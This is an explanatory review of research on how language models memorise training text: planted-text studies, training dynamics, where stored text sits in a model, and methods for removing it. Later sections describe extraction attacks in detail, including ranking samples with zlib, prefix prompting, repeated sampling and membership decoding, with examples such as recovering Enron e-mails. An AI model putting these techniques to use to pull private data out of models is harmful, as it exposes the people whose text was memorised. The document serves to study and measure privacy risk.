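Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so some groups train a few models and plant thousands of passages in the training data of each. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built *Hubble*, a public set of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and corpus size, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned how many times to insert most of these passages, from 0 to 256. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted text, so that the counts would be accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

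With the number of copies fixed, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus. This may work less well in practice, because a developer who collects five times as much web text is likely to pick up more copies of the same passage.

In the models with 1 billion parameters, memorisation depended strongly on when the copies appeared in training. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the finished model had forgotten them. When they all appeared in the last quarter, the model memorised more than it did when the copies were spread throughout training.

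The number of copies needed also depends on the test. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages planted four times than on passages left out. A test of word-for-word output detected a difference only at 16 or more copies.

The larger *Hubble* models memorised passages after fewer copies than the smaller ones, as in earlier studies. Experiments with random data suggest possible explanations. Nguyen and colleagues found that their models needed fewer repetitions to memorise strings that appeared later in training. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones, accuracy dropped to chance and then recovered faster than it had first risen. Random strings have no content in common, so the models must have become better at memorising in general. Larger models improved for longer, and the largest one-layer model memorised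 some new strings after one exposure.

Song and Ye link speed to how full a model is. Their fitted formula for the number of passes a model needs to memorise its data is about

12 × e^(11.1f)

where f is the information in the data divided by the model's capacity. A model needs about 37 passes if the data would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if the data would fill half. For the same data, a larger model has a lower f and so needs fewer passes. Both explanations could be right, but neither group tested them on natural text.

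Other developers have also planted text in training data. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes two 3-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts planted 1 to 128 times. One model trained only on text in left-to-right order. The other also trained on rearranged documents, predicting a missing middle from the text on both sides. Before planting the excerpts, the researchers scored them with a model trained only on web pages, removed those it seemed to have already learned, and divided the rest into about equally predictable groups. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open model meant for general use, also planted book passages 1 to 128 times and published the passages, so outsiders can test the released model on text with known repetition counts.

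### From planted text to natural text

A canary's exposure depends on more than the number of copies. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) further trained existing models on practical tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions, using four-digit codes as canaries. With 10,000 possible codes, the maximum exposure is about 13.3. The training answers always contained the code, but the input sometimes hid it.

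The median exposure in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the code was hidden during training, but stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances when the code was visible. The researchers hid the code for the final test in both cases. The model gains almost nothing by storing the code when it can copy it from its input.

The other canaries in the data also affected the result. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum when the data also contained canaries that appeared more often. Wei and colleagues found little interference in *Hubble*, but they compared different kinds of text, such as biographies and book passages, rather than different numbers of copies.

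Placement also mattered, and its effect depended on the training schedule. Schwarzschild and colleagues moved eight appearances of each code from the first fifth of training to the last. When the step size of the weight updates stayed constant, the median exposure rose from 3.7 to 13.3. When the step size shrank towards the end, as in many training runs, the median exposure fell from 8.8 to 1.3. The *Hubble* advice to place sensitive data early in training may fail under some schedules.

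The training method can make an even larger difference. Tan and colleagues planted secret codes in a set of questions and answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on the answers supplied, stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes, while a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO stored none of it. GRPO rewards correct answers that the model generates itself, and the model hardly ever guessed a code. But reinforcement learning does not necessarily remove what a model has already stored. Xiong and colleagues describe a study of code-writing models in which text memorised during fine-tuning often survived later reinforcement learning.

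A canary also has an exact number of copies, while natural text such as lines from a famous novel turns up in reviews, quotations and summaries, often with changes. When Wei and colleagues planted biographies in many different wordings, their larger model recalled personal details from a name alone more accurately than when it was trained on many identical copies. They also expected models to memorise passages from popular books more readily than passages from obscure ones. They found no noticeable difference at 1 billion parameters and only a slight one at 8 billion, and their experiments cannot show whether the gap grows in larger models.

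*Hubble*'s largest training runs used one-thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens that Llama 3 trained on. Adding parameters lowers the number of copies a model needs to memorize a text, while enlarging the corpus raises it, and commercial developers tend to do both at once. Planted-text experiments have measured these effects only over a limited range, so researchers cannot use them to predict how many copies of a page one of today's largest models would need. Outsiders also cannot use them to identify which books or letters a particular commercial model has stored, because they did not choose its training data and do not know how often each text appeared in it.

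## Studies of when text is stored and where in the model it sits

Planted-text experiments mostly compare finished models. To see when a model stores a passage, researchers test checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released both the checkpoints and the training text. Other researchers alter a finished model's weights or internal signals to find out which parts of the model are needed to recite a passage.

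### Following passages through training

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger models memorise text faster during training and forget less of it, and that overfitting does not fully explain this. Xiong and colleagues describe later studies in which models tended to forget passages seen early in training unless those passages appeared again. The suggested cause is that later updates shift the weights and overwrite what earlier updates stored.

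Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, used Pythia to investigate whether developers could predict what a large model will memorise. According to Xiong and colleagues, the study found that particular passages become memorised in a predictable way as models get larger or train for longer. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, cite their own earlier finding that models of different sizes memorise some of the same sequences. Developers can therefore use a small model to identify some of what a large one will memorise, but not all of it, because larger models memorise more.

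### Splitting a change in loss into its causes

In September 2026, Eichin and colleagues published a way to work out why a passage stays in a model or fades. At each training step, they split the change in the passage's loss into three kinds of contribution:

change in loss = contributions of the training passages + momentum + weight decay

Momentum carries over part of the earlier updates, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Each contribution equals

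−(sensitivity × update size × alignment)

Sensitivity measures how much the passage's loss changes when the weights change. Update size measures how far the contributor moves the weights. Alignment measures whether it moves them in a direction that lowers the loss. It ranges from 1, where the update lowers the loss as much as an update of its size can, through 0, where it has no effect, to −1.

Suppose the sensitivity is 10 and every update has size 0.01. An update from a copy of the passage, with an alignment of 0.35, lowers the passage's loss by 0.035. An update from other text, with an alignment of −0.01, raises it by 0.001, so 35 such updates cancel the benefit of the copy.

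Eichin and colleagues applied the method to models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 128 passages for each model. According to existing records, each model had memorised 64 of its passages, meaning that it could continue the first 32 tokens with the exact next 32 under greedy decoding. Some memorised passages had more than five copies in the training data and others had five or fewer. The other 64 passages were unmemorised controls, also divided by number of copies.

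In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on duplicated memorised passages diverged from the loss on control passages by step 256. The loss on rare memorised passages did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost twice the share in the controls. Its score on a basic grammar test was levelling off at about the same time, so the model stored much of this text while it was still learning the language.

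The model became able to recite passages in full later, because a single wrong token makes a recitation fail. Halfway through training, it could recite only about half of the memorised passages in full.

The alignments suggest why some passages need many copies. The alignment of a passage's own copies was 0.3 to 0.4 for duplicated memorised passages, about 0.25 for rare ones and about 0.18 for controls. But for most of training, other text and weight decay worked against the duplicated passages, while other text had almost no effect on the rare ones on average. Eichin and colleagues conclude that repetition repairs the damage from other updates, and that some rare passages last because little else disturbs them.

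This explanation is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. The rare group contains only passages that survived with few copies, so we can learn little from it about what happens to most rare text. The researchers also simulated the contributions. They inserted each passage into a batch at each checkpoint and calculated the update it would have caused. They left out momentum because Pythia's developers had not released the necessary data.

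The early differences can help forecast memorisation. At step 10,000, a simple classifier that used the loss and the decomposition's measures correctly sorted 90.6% of the passages into memorised and unmemorised, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone, a difference of eight passages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the classifier sorted 88.3% correctly with the decomposition's measures and 77.3% with the loss alone. Loss alone works less well there because large models also predict unmemorised text well.

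Eichin and colleagues' results contradict Tirumala and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise faster, but support their finding that larger models forget less. As the models got larger, training on other text and weight decay did less to counteract the memorisation of passages.

### Early storage and later copies

A model can start storing a passage early in training and later lose it, as the *Hubble* models did when all the copies came early. Models also get better at storing new text as they train. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took Pythia checkpoints from steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 and continued training them with new passages mixed into the usual data. After training on the same number of copies of a passage, the later checkpoints could recite longer stretches of it. This held even for passages with shuffled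 tokens, although the models usually recited less of those.

After training on a passage only once, in a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of an ordinary passage and 5 of a shuffled one. A single appearance had less effect on ordinary passages when batches were larger, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

Huang and colleagues also examined the rare passages that this model could reproduce. Most were filled-in templates or slight variants of other text, and an earlier checkpoint could already produce some of them before it was trained on them. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text but counted only exact copies, so some of their rare passages may have had many near-copies.

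### Heads, layers and circuits

A transformer processes text with a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token's numbers separately.

Eichin and colleagues found that memorised passages were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, and that their own copies had the most effect there, particularly in the MLPs. Yet most of the weights whose removal stopped recitation were in the attention layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, setting the most influential 0.002% of the weights to zero, excluding the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), stopped it from reciting the test passages. Removals this small raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. But the researchers chose the weights using the same 64 memorised passages, so they did not show that other stored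 text depends on these weights.

Removing a single attention head had a similar effect in models with up to 1 billion parameters. In the largest of these, zeroing one head in the lowest layer left the model able to recite 6 of the 64 passages and raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. A search of three attention layers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

Chen and colleagues tested attention heads in 20 models from six families by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. They ranked the heads by how much this disrupted the model's recall of memorised text. In OLMo 3 32B, about 1.4% of the heads ranked in the top fifth for every kind of text tested, from code to prose, but none did in the largest Pythia model. The layers containing the important heads were similar within a family but differed between families.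 The researchers suggest that the heads that ranked highly for every kind of text serve memorisation itself, but they ran this test only on memorised passages, so these heads may also be important for text the model hasn't memorised.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for circuits, small sets of connections between heads and MLPs that account for a behaviour. Among about 16 million Wikipedia passages, they found 4,047 that GPT-Neo 125M could continue perfectly for 50 tokens. They shortened each prompt until the model stopped following the stored text, which showed where recitation began. To test a connection, they replaced the signal passing along it with the signal from a contrasting prompt.

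A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, largely controlled whether recitation started, and another of 14 connections controlled whether it continued. Disrupting the larger circuit also stopped recitation already under way, cutting the share of correct next tokens from 97% to about 13%. The smaller circuit had much less control over whether recitation started. Both circuits could stop the model from reciting Wikipedia, code and web pages, but they were much less effective at making it recite.

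Lasy and colleagues propose that a small trigger circuit retrieves text from a store spread across the network. This would explain why their circuits were easy to disrupt, while Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues found in 2024 that memorised passages in the same model were hard to alter. But the evidence for the trigger is weak. The circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros or averages, so the results depended heavily on the specially chosen prompts.

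### Exchanging signals between twin models

Huang and colleagues tested how much a model's recitation of memorised text relies on abilities it would have without seeing that text. They trained two copies of a 160-million-parameter checkpoint on almost identical data, but planted passages in only one copy's data. Of about 2,000 tokens from passages that this copy memorised, the other copy correctly predicted about a quarter without having seen the passages.

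For the remaining tokens, the researchers copied internal signals from the exposed model into the unexposed one. The unexposed model then produced one or two memorised tokens but almost never four in a row, which suggests that a single signal does not contain a whole passage.

They also measured how well each component of the unexposed model could substitute for its twin:

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

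Here p_out is how often the unexposed model produces the memorised token when it receives the output of the exposed model's component. p_in is the rate when the unexposed model receives only the input to that component and processes it with its own weights, and p_none is the rate when it receives neither. If these rates were 60%, 40% and 10%, R would be 30/50, or 60%.

R was above 50% for most attention and MLP components, so weights trained without the passage could do much of what these components do. It fell to about 30% for a few components in the lower layers, which probably store information about the passage.

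In a separate test, Huang and colleagues replaced signals from the prompt with signals from random text, and some memorised tokens did not change. A closing parenthesis, for example, depended on the opening parenthesis, not the prompt. A model may therefore store only part of a passage and fill in the rest from its general knowledge of language. They conclude that developers will struggle to remove recitation without damaging the model, because recitation is so closely tied to that knowledge.

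### Removing weights that most text barely uses

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) found more separation in OLMo 2 7B. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. For a single memorised passage, it is very high in some directions, because a small change can break the recitation. Different passages depend on different directions, so when curvature is averaged over many texts, it is close to zero in directions that serve only one passage but not in those that serve many.

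The researchers estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens. They divided each weight matrix into components, using patterns in its inputs and in the gradients at its output. They kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to account for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They made this edit to two of the three MLP matrices in each of three layers.

Before the edit, the model could reproduce 99.9% of the passages in two test sets of memorised text, one from its training corpus and one of historical quotations. Afterwards, it could reproduce 3.4% of the corpus passages and 16.1% of the quotations, and its average loss on general text rose by about 0.18. A competing method, which needs examples of the text to remove, cut the figure for the corpus passages to 6%. The quotations were not among its examples, and the model could still reproduce 60% of them.

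The curvature edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Score after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same working as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On factual questions, its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. The deleted components were therefore used for arithmetic and recalling rare facts as well as for recitation. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the stored text, and they expect some of it to resurface after further training.

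### Separate store or shared machinery

The curvature edit is the best evidence that recitation is partly separable, because it also worked on passages the researchers had not targeted and left logical reasoning almost intact. The best evidence for shared machinery comes from the twin models. The two findings are compatible if a model stores details of a passage in weights that other text rarely uses, but needs its ordinary language machinery to turn those details into a passage. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found a similar overlap in models that had memorised incorrect training examples in reasoning tasks. The circuits for solving the tasks correctly appeared to form part of the circuits for recalling the errors.

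Removal experiments can easily make memorized text look more separable from the rest of the model than it is, because exact recitation is fragile. If damage to a model lowers its chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 95%, its chance of reciting 32 tokens without a mistake falls from 97% to 19%. A sharp drop in recitation is therefore weak evidence that the removed part stored the text. Researchers also need to show that removing a different part of the same size does not have the same effect, and that the model's other abilities survive.

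A test on GPT-2 XL shows why both checks are necessary. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of the model's 1,200 attention heads, choosing them so that it could still predict Wikipedia articles. The number of passages it could recite fell from 5,540 to 473, and its predictions on Wikipedia slightly improved. Removing 729 heads at random cut the number further, to 330, but ruined the model's predictions. When the researchers chose heads using a different language test, they got a different set, and removing it also sharply reduced recitation. These results suggest that the ability to recite is spread over many heads. They do not show how well the model kept its other abilities, because the researchers measured its performance mainly on the test they had used to choose the heads.

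Text may remain in a model even after selective removal. Huang and colleagues tested two methods of training GPT-Neo 125M to stop reciting particular passages. With the original prompts, the model still recited 22% of the passages in full. When the researchers shifted the prompts or replaced words with similar ones, it recited 56%.

The way developers train a model may also affect how easily stored text can be separated from the rest of it. In controlled experiments, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found that memorised natural text became entangled with general language ability. They then changed the training so that each repeated passage activated its own set of neurons, which made the stored text easier to remove without harming language ability. This worked in models with about a billion parameters, but developers have to build it in before training, so it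 cannot separate stored text in existing models.

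## Extracting training text from open-weight models

Researchers can also measure what a model has stored without looking inside it, by prompting it and comparing its output with the training data. Published extraction rates for open-weight models range from less than 0.1% to 65%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the passages, prompts and success criteria researchers choose, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

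### The attack on GPT-2

Before 2020, extraction attacks had worked only on small models in artificial set-ups, or where the attacker already knew what secret to look for. Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. OpenAI had released the model but not the training data, so the researchers could not tailor their attack to the data. Because the pages came from the public web, anything they recovered was already public.

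An initial attack generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each from an empty prompt and ranked them by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a low value means that the model gave almost every token a high probability. This turned up the full text of the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site, which appeared several hundred times among the samples. But it found no rare text, and many of the top samples were false alarms, mostly loops such as "I love you" over and over, to which large models wrongly give a high probability.

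The researchers then generated two more sets of 200,000 samples with more variety. For one set, they began each sample with 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they had collected separately. For the other, they started at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, and lowered it to normal over the first 20 tokens. The high temperature produced unusual openings, and at the normal temperature the model could then continue a memorized passage without random token choices interrupting it.

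"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" improved its ranking of GPT-2 samples by comparing the model's loss on each sample with a second measure of how predictable the text was. One measure was the sample's size after compression with zlib, a file compressor. Suppose GPT-2's loss is 100 bits on both a repeated phrase, which zlib compresses to 200 bits, and a news report, which zlib compresses only to 4,500 bits. Dividing the loss by the compressed size gives 0.5 for the phrase and 0.02 for the report, so the report ranks higher because its ratio is lower.

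A smaller version of GPT-2 can replace zlib. It can predict common phrases and counting sequences but has less capacity to memorise rare passages, so if the larger model predicts a passage much better than the smaller one does, this suggests that the larger model has memorised it. Ranking by zlib favoured widely copied text such as headlines and licences, and found only one memorised sample with random-looking strings of characters, while rankings based on two smaller GPT-2 models found 13 and 10.

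The researchers combined three sets of samples with six ranking methods, took 100 high-ranking candidates from each of the 18 combinations, and searched the web for all 1,800 by hand. OpenAI then checked the candidates against the training data. In total, 604 different samples were memorised, including 109 from news stories and 79 from log files and error reports. The best combination, web-page openings ranked with zlib, produced 67 memorised samples among its 100 candidates, while the original method produced 9.

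Together, the 604 samples contain less than a megabyte of text. That total is a poor estimate of how much GPT-2 had stored, because the researchers could check only 1,800 candidates by hand.

### The prefix test

If the training data is public, researchers can test known passages directly instead of searching for memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard method, in which researchers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and count a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. Most studies use greedy decoding. Some use different lengths, such as 32 tokens each for the prompt and the continuation.

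*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to the four GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection in which 50 tokens average about 25 words. Testing the whole collection on the largest model would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so the researchers tested samples.

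A purely random sample would have contained almost no heavily repeated text. For their main results they therefore used about 500,000 passages, with equal numbers at each level of repetition and each length up to 500 tokens. The model received everything except the last 50 tokens. Three things raised the extraction rate:

- Model size: the rate rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 6 points for each doubling.
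- Repetition: the rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, over a range from 2 to 900. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies.
- Prefix length: the 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix.

Larger models also predict unseen text better, so the researchers ran the same test on GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different set of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so general predictability explains only a small part of the result.

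The rates were much lower in a random sample of the Pile. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token passage, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time, the smallest 4% and GPT-2 XL 2%. The researchers concluded that an attacker with the right prefixes could extract at least 1% of the Pile from the largest model but not from GPT-2 XL.

Larger models also memorised more within other model families, but size alone does not show which of two models from different families memorised more. Meta trained its OPT models on deduplicated data that overlapped with the Pile but was not identical to it. An OPT model with 66 billion parameters reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether Meta's data preparation had prevented memorisation or OPT had memorised other text.

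The measured extraction rate also depends on what counts as success, because a prefix that occurs on many pages can have several true continuations. For passages with 100 copies, the model produced the expected continuation 15.8% of the time. The rate rose to 32.6% when any output that occurred somewhere in the training data counted as a success.

### Attacks without the training text

Outsiders usually don't have the true prefixes, so Nasr and colleagues tested how much could be recovered without them. They repeated the GPT-2 attack on newer models and automated the checking. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens, and searched the output for stretches of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data. They chose 50 after comparing the training data with news articles written later. Apart from quotations, no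 overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that to be safe.

Some developers had released a model's weights but not its training data. For these models, the researchers searched 9 terabytes of public web text instead. This method misses any copied text that is not in the collection, so it gives a lower limit on the amount copied.

| Model | Training data | Share of output copied | Different 50-token strings |
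|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | Public | 1.44% | 2.9 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | Public | 0.55% | 1.3 million |
| GPT-Neo 6B | Public | 0.22% | 0.6 million |
| LLaMA 65B | Secret | 0.79% | 2.9 million |
| LLaMA 7B | Secret | 0.29% | 0.6 million |
| Mistral 7B | Secret | 0.52% | 1.3 million |
| Falcon 7B | Secret | 0.07% | 0.1 million |
| OPT 6.7B | Secret | 0.09% | 0.1 million |

There are fewer separate passages than the last column suggests, because a copied stretch of 60 tokens contains 11 overlapping strings of 50. Larger models generally produced more copied text than smaller ones in the same family. Nasr and colleagues also link memorisation to the length of training. Meta trained LLaMA for longer than is efficient for its size, and OPT for less time than is efficient. The gap between Mistral and Falcon is harder to interpret because the 9 terabytes may resemble one model's training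 data more than the other's, though the researchers doubt that this explains the whole gap.

Generating a billion tokens did not reveal everything these models had memorised. When the researchers generated 500 billion tokens with GPT-Neo 6B, they found more than 30 million different memorised strings. The amount of sampling can also change which model appears to leak more. Pythia 1.4B initially produced more memorised strings than GPT-Neo 6B, but it then repeated itself more often and GPT-Neo 6B overtook it.

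Nasr and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test on the same passages from the Pile. Only about 35% of the passages that GPT-Neo 6B completed in the prefix test also appeared when it generated text freely, even after several hundred billion tokens. Of all the passages that appeared in the freely generated text, a quarter had failed the prefix test. The prefix test is therefore a useful guide to what an outsider could obtain, but not a strict upper limit.

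The published rates for this one model differ by a factor of almost 300:

| Procedure, applied to GPT-Neo 6B | Rate |
|---|---|
| 450-token prefix, sample with many repeated passages | 65% |
| 50-token prefix, sample with many repeated passages | 33% |
| 950-token prefix, random sample | 7% |
| Free writing, share of output copied | 0.22% |

### The chance of success over many tries

A single greedy output can miss a passage that the model is quite likely to produce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding matched the training text for 36 tokens, then missed a token that the model ranked second. With that token in place, the model would have ranked every later token first. With random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole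 50-token suffix, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

If p is the probability of producing the suffix in one try, the probability of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has probability p = 0.01 of producing the target text, the chance of at least one success is just under 10% after ten tries, 50% after 69 and 95% after about 300. Hayes and colleagues can compute p directly, so they don't need to make the tries. Their measure depends on the number of tries and the minimum chance of success that counts as extraction. They recommend no values for either, since a small chance of leaking a card number may matter more than a large chance of leaking a stock phrase.

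One study tested 10,000 e-mails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With repeated sampling, the rates rose to maximums of 9.04% and 16.07%. They could go no higher because the sampling rule only picks from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can't produce a suffix that contains any other token. Some of the suffixes counted in these maximums are so unlikely to be generated that no real attacker would obtain them.

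When an attacker had only a few tries, the greedy rate overstated how much they could extract. If extraction means at least an even chance of success, an attacker on Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 tries per e-mail to match the greedy rate. The choice of measure also reversed one comparison, since Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B but a lower rate for every number of tries.

With enough tries, a model might produce a predictable suffix that it had never seen. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 messages from a later spam collection. Even with 500,000 tries, Pythia 2.8B had a 90% chance of producing the suffix for only 0.3% of these messages, compared with 4.4% of the Enron e-mails. This difference is reassuring, but spam differs from office e-mail in other ways too, so a closely matched comparison like the one Cooper and colleagues recommend would be stronger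 evidence.

Developers often publish memorisation rates when they release a model. The reports on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3 measure these rates with the greedy prefix test. Nasr and colleagues, citing Google's PaLM 2 report among others, put the typical rate for large models at roughly 1% of the training data with a prefix of about 50 tokens. According to Hayes and colleagues, such figures can understate what a patient attacker could extract and overstate what an ordinary user would see. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurements when the training data is secret.

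### Near-copies

An exact-match test rejects a page of copied text if one dash has an extra space after it. Allowing for small differences is easy with greedy decoding, since there is only one output to compare. Finding the total probability of all near-copies is much harder, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. Estimating the total by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

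Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a shortcut. Beam search keeps several partial continuations at once. Their version works as follows:

1. Start from the prefix and extend each partial continuation with each of its 40 most likely next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable results and extend them again.
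3. At the 50th token, keep all of the results, up to 800.
4. Select those within five edits of the true suffix, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token, and add up their probabilities.

The sum is a lower limit because the search may have dropped other near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as 20 random samples. It works because likely continuations consist mostly of the model's top-ranked tokens. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.001, at most nine of its tokens can differ from the top-ranked token at their position. Any lower-ranked token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the continuation's probability below 0.001.

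For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix. Its chance of producing either the exact suffix or one of the near-copies found in the search was at least 71.6%.

The researchers also tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. They counted a passage as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in a thousand tries on average:

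| Criterion | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The full method therefore found about four times as many passages as the usual test. Extraction rates stayed near zero for 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained, so the looser criterion produced very few false positives.

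Larger models had more passages that were extractable only as near-copies. For *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 7B had 76 such passages and Llama 2 70B had 1,606. For 1,289 of the 1,606, the exact text had zero probability under the sampling rule. The near-copies typically differed from the original in spacing, punctuation or spelling. The model may have learned from several editions, so some near-copies could be exact copies of another edition.

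### Partly memorised text and computer code

Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), measured how close a model comes to reciting a passage. They gave Pythia models the true text up to each position and counted the tokens that the model did not rank as most likely. Pythia 6.9B predicted all of the last ten tokens correctly in 10.5% of 7,000 passages from seven parts of the Pile, and missed one or two in about 19%.

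They call all the remaining passages partly memorised, which is too strong, because any competent model will guess several of the next ten tokens in an English sentence it has never seen. The passages with one or two misses are still interesting, since an attacker who could correct those tokens would have the whole suffix.

Chen and Shokri's membership decoding tries to do this by building the comparison from the GPT-2 attack into the choice of each token. At every step, it takes the 20 most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest score

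2p / (1.5q + 0.5)

where p is the token's probability in the target model and q its probability in a much smaller reference model. Suppose a common word has p = 0.45 and q = 0.40, while the true next word has p = 0.35 and q = 0.02. Greedy decoding picks the common word. Membership decoding gives it a score of 0.82 and the true word 1.32, so it picks the true word. The constant 0.5 prevents a very unlikely token from winning just because the reference model considers it even less likely.

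The method recovered some ten-token suffixes with one or two misses. Greedy decoding cannot produce any of these suffixes. The method needs only a reference model with the same tokens and the probabilities of the top 20 tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide. A reference model with 70 million parameters was enough for a target with 12 billion.

Code had by far the highest rate in this study, with the model getting all ten tokens right in more than 40% of the GitHub passages. It need not have memorised all of these passages, because programs are full of fixed phrases and many programmers write the same short routine independently. Longer matches are better evidence of memorisation. In the prefix test by Carlini and colleagues, the largest GPT-Neo model completed a 50-token passage of cryptography code exactly, while the smaller models wrote similar-looking code that did something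 else. The same paper mentions an early study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which most memorised output appeared after prompts with long excerpts that closely resembled the training data.

Token matching can also miss copied code. If a model reproduces a function but renames a variable that occurs ten times, the function still does the same job, but even a matching test that allows five edits won't count it as copied. These extraction rates therefore don't measure how often models copy what a program does.

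### Combined attacks and surrounding text

A longer prefix extracts more text on average, but not for every passage. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) tested Pythia on 100,000 training passages and found some that the model completed after a short prefix but not after a long one. Masking tokens or adding random characters to the prompt sharply reduced the extraction rate, but also extracted a few passages that the clean prompt had missed.

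The researchers therefore counted a passage as extracted if any of several attempts succeeded. Varying the prompt raised the total by more than 20%. Using several checkpoints of the same model raised it by up to half, which fits the evidence that models lose some stored passages during training while storing others. Combining all the variations doubled the extraction rate. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the rates, but combined attacks still extracted more than single ones.

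This is a realistic concern for open-weight models, since developers often release several sizes and versions trained on much the same text. But the researchers checked every attempt against the true suffix, which an outsider usually can't do.

In ordinary use, a prefix often appears in a prompt with instructions or documents. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) placed a closely related or unrelated document before each of 50,000 prefixes from the web pages in the Pile. They tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted a 32-token suffix as exposed if the model gave it a probability above about one in nine million.

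Most exposed suffixes stayed exposed whichever document preceded the prefix, especially when the prefix was longer. Adding a document mainly affected borderline cases, pushing some above the exposure threshold but more below it. Supplying documents to a chatbot therefore lowers the average exposure rate without protecting the most strongly memorised text.

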